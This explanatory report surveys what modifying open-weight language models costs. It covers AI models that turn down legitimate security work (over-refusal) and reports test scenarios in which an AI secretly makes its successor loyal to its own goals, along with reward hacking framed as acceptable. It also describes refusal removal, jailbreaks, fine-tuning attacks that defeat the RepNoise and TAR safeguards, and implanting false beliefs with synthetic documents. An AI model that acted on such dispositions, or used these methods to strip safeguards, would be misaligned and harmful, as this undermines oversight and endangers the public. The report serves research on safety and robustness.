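Human experts identified about 300 topics censored in China, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. Perplexity then built a classifier to find prompts on these topics and collected 40,000 of them in several languages. It paired each prompt with a factual answer, including a chain of reasoning in R1's usual style, and fine-tuned R1 on the pairs. Perplexity didn't disclose where the answers came from, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from DeepSeek R1*.

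R1 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. If the examples averaged 2,000 tokens, one pass over them would cost around 60 dollars by the 6 × N × D formula. The actual cost must have been much higher, because updating every weight takes more than a hundred H100s for memory alone, and someone had to produce and check the 40,000 answers.

Perplexity tested R1 1776 on about 1,000 sensitive prompts, with people and language models as judges. The original R1 had censored its answers to around 85% of them, and R1 1776 censored none. The company also checked whether the model had lost other abilities. Its score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, fell from 80.96% to 79.8%, and its scores on three other public benchmarks changed by a few tenths of a percentage point. The *R1 1776* model card describes the new model as "unbiased, accurate, and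 factual".

Outside tests were less favourable. China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (2025) found more nuanced answers in English, but the Chinese answers on Perplexity's free service were largely unchanged. In Chinese, the model still described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China and praised the government's record in Xinjiang. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) found that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 answered on all ten groups of topics at full precision, but refused all ten with its weights rounded to 8 bits. Users who round the weights could therefore bring back some of the censorship without knowing it.

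*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats R1's censorship as neither a surface layer that can simply be removed nor a permanent feature, and describes a second group that reduced it by editing or compressing the weights most closely associated with it. But a fixed list of test questions can make a partial change look complete. Opinions can also pass from one model to another by accident. Bespoke Labs, a Californian company, used R1 to train its own model, and the China Media Project found that that model advised users to keep an open mind about Taiwan before insisting that Taiwan belongs to China.

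Raw text can shift opinions too, without any question-and-answer pairs. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Meta's Llama 2 13B on news articles scripted by the Chinese state, then gave it ordinary English-language post-training. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on only 6,400 articles answered questions in Chinese more favourably to the Chinese government than the original model did. At 1,000 tokens per article, the continued pretraining would cost less than 2 dollars. State-controlled but unscripted news on the same subjects had a weaker effect. Llama 2 was originally trained on relatively little Chinese text, which probably made it easier to influence than a model with a broad Chinese training set.

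### Dispositions under pressure

If pretraining text can shift a model's opinion of a government, it may also affect how the model behaves when its own interests seem to be at stake. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

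The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Before any post-training, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, the filtered model 31%, the model with the good examples 9% and the model with the bad examples 51%. With the good examples, the rate also fell from 40% to 6% on scenarios that the synthetic documents had not covered.

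Choosing at random between two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% is closer to indifference than to a strong tendency to misbehave. The good examples gave the model a clear preference, much of which survived post-training. All the models had the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. Afterwards, under a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the good examples. This is consistent with what other researchers call elasticity, models' tendency to drift back towards behaviour learned in pretraining.

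The bad examples did not have the same lasting effect. After post-training, the model that had read them chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. The post-training data also matched the test poorly, because its safety examples mostly concerned harmful user requests rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. More relevant examples might have closed the gap between the models.

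Installing such a disposition doesn't require pretraining from scratch. Each full training run took about 20,000 H100-hours, or about $80,000, but the researchers also trained a finished base model on another billion tokens, half of them from synthetic documents about well-behaved AI. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the one that had received such documents throughout. By the formula, computing for the extra billion tokens costs about $140, and repeating the supervised part of post-training costs about $550 more. A downstream actor would also need the synthetic documents and a copy of the model from before post-training, which developers don't always release. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 points lower on average across seven general benchmarks.

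It is less clear how hard it would be to remove a disposition. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the effect persisted through further training that did not target alignment, but they did not try RL or the more extensive post-training that leading developers use. Their models were also too small for long tasks with tools, where an AI would have to carry out a deception rather than choose one from two written options. Follow-up work has begun to test stronger claims, and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) checks whether a persona survives direct edits to the model's weights.

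## How long does refusal behaviour last?

A model that anyone can download keeps its refusals until someone removes them, which takes little money or skill. On a hosted service, refusals last as long as the developer maintains them. Researchers have designed safeguards to survive retraining, but outside tests have found them much weaker than their designers claimed.

### Refusals and filters

To teach a model to refuse, developers usually write a policy on what it should decline, then train it on examples that follow the policy, as *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) explains. People write some of the examples and software generates others. The model learns to decline requests that resemble the ones in the examples.

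This training mainly changes whether the model answers. It has much less effect on what the model would say if it did. The probability of a particular harmful answer is

p(answer) = p(model complies) × p(answer | model complies)

Refusal training lowers the first factor. If it falls from 90% to 1%, the harmful answer becomes 90 times less likely, but the second factor, which depends on what the model learned in pretraining, may barely change. Telling such a model to comply takes −log₂ 0.01, or just under 7 bits of information, while supplying a page of facts it had never learned would take thousands.

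Users can sometimes get past refusals with text alone, which shows that the knowledge is still in the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that the security company Mindgard had got past the refusals of Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, this way. After a week of work, Mindgard had the model producing instructions for bombs and chemical weapons. CBS doesn't say whether the instructions would have worked.

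Hosted services back up the model's refusals with separate programs that screen requests and answers, and with staff who can ban accounts. These protections don't come with the weights. A developer can publish a filter alongside a model, but anyone who downloads the model can choose not to run it. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that an open-weight model therefore has to rely on safeguards in the weights, and that almost all of these are easy to remove.

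### The price and spread of removal

Removing refusals used to take a senior data scientist. The head of an AI security company told NPR in May 2026 that anyone with an internet connection and a 400-dollar laptop can now do it (WXXI News, *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*). The process can take only a few minutes.

Tampering can weaken a model's refusals without damaging the model much. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied. It counted only tampering that lowered a model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth, because a badly damaged model may comply with everything and still be of little use. Within that limit,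 every model scored above 0.74 in the worst case.

Hugging Face listed about 600 models altered by one common method in 2024 and over 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News. By October, CBS News found more than 8,000 by searching for the method's name. These counts leave out models altered in other ways and may include several copies of the same model.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour, and 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. About 89 new originals appeared each month until late 2025, when software that automates the removal came out. The rate then rose to about 338 a month. These totals are approximate because a language model sorted the models and nobody checked its accuracy. An earlier study, *Consiglieres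 in the Shadow* (2025), used a different method and found 11,598 altered models among more than 700,000. Hugging Face had flagged only 16.5% of the altered models.

Some of these models still refuse some unsafe requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey of 8,608 altered models, in which the models complied with an average of 74.1% of unsafe requests.

The copies make the change hard to reverse. If Hugging Face deletes an original, other accounts and websites still have it. Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, so a platform could do more by acting against them than against the thousand or so people who make originals. But one of the three has already disappeared from Hugging Face, and 10a Labs says copies of that account's 936 models survive elsewhere.

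### Safeguards that were supposed to last

Qi and colleagues re-examined two safeguards that their designers had presented as durable. The first, RepNoise, scrambles a model's internal representation of harmful questions, which is meant to stop the model from learning to answer them. Its designers reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

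The second, TAR, comes from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025). Qi and colleagues tested a version that targets knowledge rather than refusals. It is meant to make a model fail multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, even after retraining. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's designers claimed that it could resist up to 5,000 training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once after a batch of examples. In the abstract of the conference paper, the designers claim only "hundreds of steps".

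Qi and colleagues first repeated the original tests with the designers' own models, code and settings. The RepNoise test had always used the training examples in the same order, so every run gave the same result. With the order shuffled, five runs gave very different results. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR's model started at about 25% on the biology questions, the score expected from guessing. Its designers had reported that two of the attacks Qi and colleagues repeated failed completely and that a third raised the score to about 45%. Each attack's best score over five runs was above 60%, close to that of the original, unprotected model.

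An attacker can keep trying and use the best result. If one attempt in five works, an attacker who makes ten has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. A single test run can easily miss such a weakness, and so can an average. TAR's headline result was the mean over 28 attacks, most of them variations on the same method. Its designers knew that one common form of fine-tuning broke the safeguard, but only two of the 28 attacks used it.

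Attacks also worked more reliably when Qi and colleagues replaced the designers' training code with a widely used library. They suspect that TAR worked largely by making the first few steps of retraining unstable, which wrecked the model before it could recover anything. When training was more stable, most of the protection disappeared.

Even the wording around a question could change the result. An early release of TAR's model scored near chance when graded only on which answer letter it ranked highest, but above 45% when the questions came in its usual chat format and a person or another model read the whole reply. A later release fixed this but was overcautious about harmless biology.

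Neither method erased the information it targeted. Both models largely recovered their harmful abilities after training on data without the harmful material, and for RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough. Those examples couldn't have taught the model the missing information, so it must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken ordinary refusals.

Qi and colleagues tested only two methods, and they acknowledge that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases. They want designers to state exactly what a safeguard withstands, as safe makers do. A safe with a TL-15 rating, for example, can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found a similar gap between claimed and confirmed resistance. Designers often reported that their safeguards resisted thousands or tens of thousands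 of training steps, but the most that outside testers could confirm was several hundred.

### Following a model through retraining

Testing a model only before and after retraining can't distinguish a safeguard that fails almost immediately from one that lasts for most of the run. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, instead test the model at the start and after every 100 steps of a 500-step attack. Each time they measure its safety, which is the share of hazardous-biology questions it gets wrong, and its capability, which is its average score on three general tests. Like the TAR results, these figures are about knowledge rather than refusals, though users can substitute other tests. The two numbers are multiplied together:

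tamper resistance score at step t = safety(t) × capability(t)

The summary measure, the tamper resistance integral, is the area under this score over the whole run. The score is safety multiplied by capability, so a model can't do well just by becoming useless. The published values appear to be divided by the length of the run, which makes them averages. For example, if a model's safety falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.3 while its capability stays at 0.6, its score falls from 0.36 to 0.18 and averages 0.27.

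Microsoft's Phi-3-Mini scored highest of the 11 models tested, at 0.358. TAR's model scored lowest, at 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its average safety was 0.917, but its average capability was only 0.144. Guessing on four-option questions would give about 0.75 for safety and 0.25 for capability. The model therefore answered fewer questions correctly than guessing would on both kinds of test, probably because it often failed to give an answer that the scoring software could read.

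The integral depends on both how well a model starts and how much it declines. A model that falls steadily from 0.5 to 0.2 averages 0.35, so it outranks one that stays at 0.3. Small differences in the ranking also mean little. A version of Llama 3 8B with a defence called latent adversarial training scored 0.321, and an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Changing the number of examples per step moved the unprotected model's score by 0.022, about four times the gap between the two models.

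Training steps are also cheap. The full 500-step attack processes at most 8.2 million tokens, which would cost about $1.30 in computing for an 8-billion-parameter model at the prices used earlier. Running 5,000 steps of the same size would cost about $13. A safeguard that withstood thousands of steps would therefore add very little to the computing bill, though an attacker would also have to find suitable data and settings.

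### Reasons to change refusals

Adding or refining refusals should be cheap for the same reasons. A bank could train its assistant to decline requests for investment advice with a run no larger than the two-dollar one described earlier. Writing the policy and checking the examples would cost far more, because it is often hard to decide what a model should refuse. For example, the cybersecurity framework mentioned above has five criteria for assessing a request: how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much it would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for it, and how technically complex it is.

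Refusals that are too broad harm legitimate users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,390 real examples from a student competition in defending computer networks. The models refused requests containing security-related words 2.72 times as often as neutral requests with the same meaning. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software. They refused more often when users said they had permission. The models seem to have learned to react to wording that resembles an attack, regardless of who is asking or why.

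Hugging Face ran into this problem in July 2026, when an autonomous AI agent system broke into its systems, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents turned out to come from an OpenAI test. OpenAI had turned off its models' safety guardrails for the test, according to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026). Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked them because the logs were full of real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. With it they analysed more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours instead of days, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face says an AI agent hacked its infrastructure*. Running the model themselves also kept stolen credentials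 from leaving the company.

This is better evidence for hosting a model oneself than for removing its refusals, because the reports describe Hugging Face hosting GLM 5.2, not retraining it. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the closed developers OpenAI and Anthropic give approved security workers access to their most capable models for this kind of work. This alternative helps only people approved before an emergency.

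In July, more than 70 companies signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing in part that defenders need them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good, but disputed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely where attackers have a strong advantage, and wanted rigorous tests before release to settle the question.

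People also remove refusals for research, for police simulations of terrorist attacks, and because they object to a few companies deciding what a model may output. Samuel Hunter, a counterterrorism researcher, told NPR that he worried more about altered models encouraging users than about the information they provide. Some of these models praise a user's plan to build a bomb in the cheerful tone of an ordinary assistant.

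10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that were built with altered models, and classified 25% as explicitly malicious. The other 75% could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. General-purpose chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processors at 16% each.

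## What does it cost to add knowledge the model lacks?

A model may have learned an answer it refuses to give, but its weights contain nothing about bank products or court judgments that appeared after its training ended. The computing and data needed to add such knowledge depend on how much the model has to learn and how widely it has to apply it. Changing the answer to one question costs less than a cent in computing. Researchers have used 10,000 to 40,000 documents per fact to make a model apply a new fact wherever it is relevant and keep giving it when challenged. Adding a field such as medicine or law usually takes tens of billions of tokens.

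### Facts seen once

A model of ordinary size has plenty of room for new facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found that models could store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, measured on simple facts such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). A model with 7 billion parameters could therefore hold 14 billion bits, more than the paper's estimate for English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. A library of 1.3 million tokens takes at most 22 million bits to encode, at 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 128,000. However, pretraining may already have filled much of the model's capacity, in which case new facts would compete with old ones for space.

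Getting a fact into the weights in a usable form is harder. According to *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024), a model needs hundreds to thousands of varied statements of a fact to learn it. A model trained on the sentence "Ilse Brandt drafted the Lund treaty" learns to continue "Ilse Brandt drafted" with the name of the treaty. But it gets no practice at producing the person's name after the treaty's, which it must do to answer "Who drafted the Lund treaty?" Researchers call the resulting failure the reversal curse. Training on text that presents the fact in other orders, and alongside other facts, prepares the model for more questions.

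Fine-tuning on questions and answers supplies little of this variety, and it can make the model hallucinate, or state falsehoods as fact, more often. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) varied the share of training examples that contained facts the model lacked. The model learned those examples much more slowly than the familiar ones, and as it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) cites later studies that found the same effect in long answers and in general instruction data.

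*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) attributes most of the damage from teaching a model new facts to interference between those facts and similar old ones. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, a model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning that "Loc_fcfb42" is in Greece caused no such mistakes, even alongside many other new facts. A common guess was that unfamiliar examples teach a model to assert things it has no basis for, but that alone would not explain why only the city-like name caused these mistakes.

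Self-distillation, which trains the model partly on its own earlier outputs, reduced the interference and let the model learn the new facts. Freezing some of the weights also reduced hallucination, but the model failed to learn the facts. Freezing therefore suits a downstream actor who wants to add a new task or format but no new knowledge.

### Altering one fact

A downstream actor can change a single answer, such as the name of a company's chief executive, by training a small adapter on a few sentences. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) used rank-20 adapters on two kinds of attention matrix and passed over the examples up to eight times. If the examples came to 1,000 tokens, this would cost about a tenth of a cent for an 8-billion-parameter model. The paper counted an update as successful when the model assigned the new answer a higher probability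 than a list of alternatives. A model can pass that test and still get related questions wrong, and the paper's main finding is that updates to popular knowledge spread more of these errors.

Other methods skip training and overwrite the weights that seem to store a fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a leading one, AlphaEdit, in *Believe It or Not*. It accepts only simple substitutions, such as changing the best temperature for baking a cake from 350°F to 450°F, so the researchers broke longer claims into single-sentence edits. The edits often changed one aspect or consequence of a claim and left the model inconsistent about the rest. An edited model might give the new temperature when asked directly but use the old one in a recipe.

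### Implanting a belief

Slocum and colleagues had much more success with synthetic document fine-tuning. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which a claim was true. A language model proposed kinds of documents that might mention the claim, such as textbooks and news articles, then wrote and revised examples. The researchers trained an adapter for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a special marker at the start of each synthetic document, the model brought up the claim in unrelated conversations.

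They repeated this for 24 false claims and tested whether each one worked like knowledge from pretraining. One group of tests checked whether the model used the claim without a reminder. For example, a model trained on the claim that cakes bake at 450°F should use that temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and should allow for the extra heat when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The trained models did well on these tests, as did models given the claim only in a persuasive system prompt, except on claims that contradicted basic science or history.

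The prompted models were much less likely than the trained ones to keep the false belief when challenged. In one test, the researchers told each model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, and asked it to answer from first principles. In another, a second model argued against the claim over four turns. The trained models mostly kept the belief, and letting them reason for up to 1,200 tokens made little difference. But a model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, then correctly called it false when asked to find the errors in a text.

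The researchers also examined the models' activations with probes, simple classifiers that learn to separate true statements from false ones. A standard probe classed most of the implanted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained on a mixture of implanted truths and falsehoods in an 8-billion-parameter model, still picked out most of the false ones, missing only the more plausible claims about recent events. Slocum and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the model disbelieves those claims, because synthetic documents also differ from ordinary text in style.

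*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) allows a better estimate of the cost. It trained the same Llama model on about 56,000 synthetic documents, or 200 million tokens. The documents presented reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring, as compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find the flaws. Training an adapter on those tokens costs about 190 dollars by the formula, and adding an equal amount of web text doubles that. Writing the documents would cost 1,000 dollars at an assumed price of 5 dollars per million generated tokens. The training was meant to stop a model that learned to reward hack from becoming misaligned more broadly, but it did not. Slocum and colleagues had tested only isolated factual claims, so their success may not extend to beliefs about what is acceptable.

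Repeating the process for every new fact is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to avoid this by training a single model on documents about thousands of facts, each document preceded by its fact in a tag. Users could then put a new fact in the tag. On simple questions, the model acted on facts it had never trained on, without attributing them to the prompt, 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably raised these rates. When a user pushed back, the model gave up its beliefs more readily than models trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact, but those single-fact models had become worse at telling real things from invented ones.

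### Teaching a small library

Most organisations that want to add knowledge have a collection of documents rather than a single fact. Yang and colleagues tested this case with 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens, and 4,609 multiple-choice questions about them. Llama 3 8B answered 39.5% of the questions correctly without seeing the texts, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Continued pretraining on the texts themselves lowered the score. The researchers suspected that repeated training on such a narrow collection harmed the model's general English, and that the texts stated each fact in too few ways.

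Their solution, EntiGraph, used GPT-4 Turbo to expand the library to 455 million tokens, about 350 times its original size. For each text, GPT-4 Turbo listed the important people, places and concepts. Then, given the text again and two or three items from the list, it wrote about how they were related. A list of thirty items gives 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, so the method can produce a lot of varied text from one article.

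EntiGraph adds no facts to the original documents, but it makes their implicit connections explicit. If one passage links A to B and another links B to C, a model trained on the originals may learn both links and still miss the link between A and C. EntiGraph can produce a document that states this link. Yang and colleagues modelled the process as filling in a network of links, in which the model can never learn a link unless a chain of existing links implies it. The model learns well-connected links early and remote ones late, so progress is fast at first and then plateaus.

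Training on the full 455 million tokens raised the score to 56.2%. Simply rephrasing the texts was much less effective. With x as the number of synthetic tokens in millions, the researchers fitted this curve to their results:

accuracy (%) = 64.55 − 13.84 × 0.9989ˣ − 8.47 × 0.8961ˣ − 3.93 × 0.0546ˣ

The last term almost disappears within 2 million tokens and the one before it within about 50 million. After that, all the improvement comes from the slowest term. The cost of each point in the table is based on 4 dollars per H100-hour, the researchers' measured training speed of 6,090 tokens a second on eight H100s, and their two passes over the data.

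| Synthetic tokens | Accuracy on the fitted curve | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 42.9% | about $3 |
| 10 million | 48.0% | about $29 |
| 100 million | 52.2% | about $290 |
| 455 million | 56.2% | about $1,330 |
| 1 billion (extrapolated) | about 60% | about $2,900 |

The full run took about 41 hours, or 330 H100-hours. The cost estimate from the formula 6 × N × D is only about 144 dollars because it is based on 34% of peak speed, and this run reached about 4%. A better setup could therefore cut the cost considerably, as could cheaper hardware. At the 1.75 dollars per GPU-hour that Tice and colleagues assumed for their training, the same hours would cost about 580 dollars.

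Generating the text probably cost more than training on it. At $5 per million tokens, 455 million tokens would cost about $2,300, not counting the charge for sending the whole article with every request. That charge adds more to the cost per generated token when outputs are short. Yang and colleagues spent over $5,000 to produce 28 million tokens of questions and answers about the same library.

More synthetic text helps only if it stays varied. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) had a model choose its own ways of studying each document, such as drawing analogies or testing its recall. Results kept improving up to 4 billion generated words, while the gains from paraphrases and question-and-answer pairs levelled off.

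### A profession or a language

Projects that add knowledge of a whole field usually have enough real text and don't need to expand it. According to Yang and colleagues, the legal model SaulLM-7B was trained on 30 billion tokens and the medical model MediTron on 46.7 billion. By the formula, one pass costs about $4,200 for SaulLM-7B and $65,000 for the 70-billion-parameter MediTron. The same kind of training can also restore knowledge that a developer deliberately filtered out.

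In the largest recent run in this line of work, *Active Reading* generated 1 trillion tokens of synthetic text from Wikipedia to train a model called Meta WikiExpert. A single pass over that much text would cost about $160,000 for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is closer to the cost of pretraining than of fine-tuning. *EVE* (2026) used the same technique for a model specialising in Earth observation.

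When the missing knowledge is a language, the cost also depends on the starting model's tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. A tokenizer built mainly for English may break a common Hebrew word into many pieces. If Hebrew takes twice as many tokens as necessary, both training and later use cost roughly twice as much. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) therefore chose base models whose tokenizers handled Hebrew efficiently, the largest of which had 24 billion parameters. It trained them once on its whole dataset, then again on a fifth of it with longer passages. With a hypothetical dataset of 100 billion tokens, training the largest model this way would cost about 57,000 dollars.

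Teaching the model to use the language in conversation costs much less. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), supervised fine-tuning and preference training together took about 56 GPU-hours for the 8-billion-parameter model, or about $220 at $4 per GPU-hour. Preference training used a tenth of the learning rate of the stage before it, because it was meant to correct behaviour, not add knowledge. The same stages took 222 GPU-hours for a second model with 30 billion parameters. That model uses only about 3 billion parameters per token, so by the formula it should have needed fewer GPU-hours per token than the smaller one. Splitting it across 16 processors probably accounts for some of the difference.

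### Adapters and large amounts of knowledge

Adapters have fewer parameters than the full model for storing facts. A rank-16 adapter on all the main matrices of Llama 3 8B has about 42 million. If each held 2 bits, as in a full model, the adapter could store 84 million bits. That would be more than enough for the 1.3-million-token library, which needs at most 22 million bits. But if a legal model gained a hundredth of a bit of new knowledge from each of 30 billion tokens, it would need to store 300 million bits.

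Experiments have found such a limit, but their results differ on when it matters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that LoRA teaches a model less than full fine-tuning does but preserves more of its earlier abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545 on tests of those abilities, and one with a rank-256 adapter scored 0.617. After training on mathematics, the two forgot about equally. Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that LoRA matches full fine-tuning when it is applied to enough of the layers.

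More recent results suggest the outcome depends largely on rank. *Learning New Facts with QLoRA* (Zheng, Warichet and colleagues, 2026) compared ranks from 8 to 64, using a version of LoRA that rounds the frozen weights to save memory. Models trained at low ranks learned fewer facts but kept their performance on unrelated tests. Those trained at higher ranks were better at answering reworded questions about the new facts but lost more performance elsewhere. The trade-off was weaker for mathematics, where the model had already learned much of the skill in pretraining. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updated the small model Gemma-3-1B with news. The smallest adapters did slightly worse than full continued pretraining, and larger ones matched or slightly beat it.

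A downstream actor could also divide the knowledge among many small adapters, since adapters of lower rank store more knowledge per parameter. But *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) found that the system may send a question to the wrong adapter, and that merged adapters can interfere with each other.

Training settings explain some of the disagreement. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reproduced the 2024 result when it used only the learning rate at which each method learned most. When it also tried lower rates, it always found a fully fine-tuned model that learned more and forgot less than LoRA. Short training runs can also understate how much an adapter can hold. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) trained for up to 256,000 steps and found that measurements at 16,000 steps understated capacity by 14 to 34%.

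### Supplying documents instead

For many document collections, the cheapest option is retrieval, in which a search program adds relevant passages to each question. Retrieval raised Llama 3 8B's score on Yang and colleagues' questions from 39.5% to 60.4%, compared with 56.2% for continued pretraining. The model can use new documents as soon as someone adds them to the index, and it can quote its source.

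Retrieval lengthens every prompt but adds little computation. Processing a 5,000-token article with an 8-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10¹³ operations, or about 0.03 cents at the prices used earlier. The 1,330-dollar training run would have to replace about 5 million such readings to pay for itself, not counting the cost of the synthetic text. Training makes more sense for a model that answers a huge number of questions about a collection that rarely changes.

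It can also produce better answers. Combining retrieval with the trained model raised the score to 62.6%. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) found that when an 8-billion-parameter model was trained on up to 700 million tokens of synthetic text, its performance levelled off below that of retrieval with each of four existing ways of generating the text. Training on a mix of synthetic documents and synthetic questions and answers outperformed retrieval.

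A model can fail to understand a document even when the search finds the right one. In Yang and colleagues' test, the search program found the right article more than 99% of the time, yet Llama 3 8B missed about four questions in ten. GPT-4, given the correct article, answered 86% correctly. Retrieval also depends on the question containing something to search for. A request for oven software doesn't indicate that a particular article on baking temperatures is relevant, but a model with the relevant fact in its weights can still apply it. And a few retrieved pages of Cantonese won't make a model fluent in it, because fluency draws on vocabulary and grammar from far more text than a search can supply with each question.

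## How much training does better reasoning take?

A downstream actor can roughly double a good model's score on competition mathematics with less than 30 dollars of computing. A model that learned too little mathematics in pretraining gains much less from the same training. Coming close to the best reasoning models of early 2025 took hundreds of times as many training examples.

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of steps, often checking them, before answering. The two main ways to train one are imitation, which means fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model, and reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers.

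### Imitating a stronger model

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used imitation to train Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. They collected 59,029 questions, more than half of them in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a chain of reasoning and an answer for each. They discarded questions that Qwen2.5 could already solve, then picked 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning on these took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is about 7 H100-hours, or 28 dollars at the price used earlier.

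The model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions, it rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. The researchers then raised the AIME score to 56.7% without further training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" instead, and the model often went back and found a mistake. This made the answers longer, and the gains levelled off after about six repetitions.

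Only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions were correct, according to the researchers' automatic grader, so the examples probably taught the model less about mathematics than about working at length and checking its own work.

Choosing the examples well mattered more than having a lot of them. Training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave an AIME score of only 36.7%. Training on all 59,029 gave 53.3%, no clear improvement over the chosen 1,000 on a 30-problem test, and took 394 H100-hours, or about 1,600 dollars. But the researchers needed the whole pool to choose from. Generating its solutions would cost about 1,500 dollars, assuming 5,000 tokens per solution and 5 dollars per million tokens.

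Other 32-billion-parameter models show what more imitation can achieve. The scores in the table come from Muennighoff and colleagues. The last two costs are estimates that assume each example took as much computing as in the 59,029-example run.

| Model | Worked solutions | AIME 2024 | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | none | 26.7% | none |
| s1, without added "Wait"s | 1,000 | 50.0% | $28 |
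| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 | 63.3% | about $450 |
| 32B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 | 800,000 | 72.6% | about $21,000 |

The first 1,000 examples added 23 percentage points, and increasing the number to 800,000 added another 23. Part of the second gain probably came from a better teacher model, because the last two models were trained on R1's outputs and s1 was trained on Gemini's. R1 itself scored 79.8%.

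In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) raised the same starting model's AIME score from 16.5% to 57.1% with only 817 examples. They began with tens of millions of problems, kept those that even strong reasoning models often failed, and selected solutions with clearly explained steps and frequent checks. Training the starting model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions instead lowered its score to 6.5%. Muennighoff and colleagues measured the untrained model at 26.7%, about three problems higher than Ye and colleagues did, probably because the test settings differed. Differences of a few points between these papers therefore mean little.

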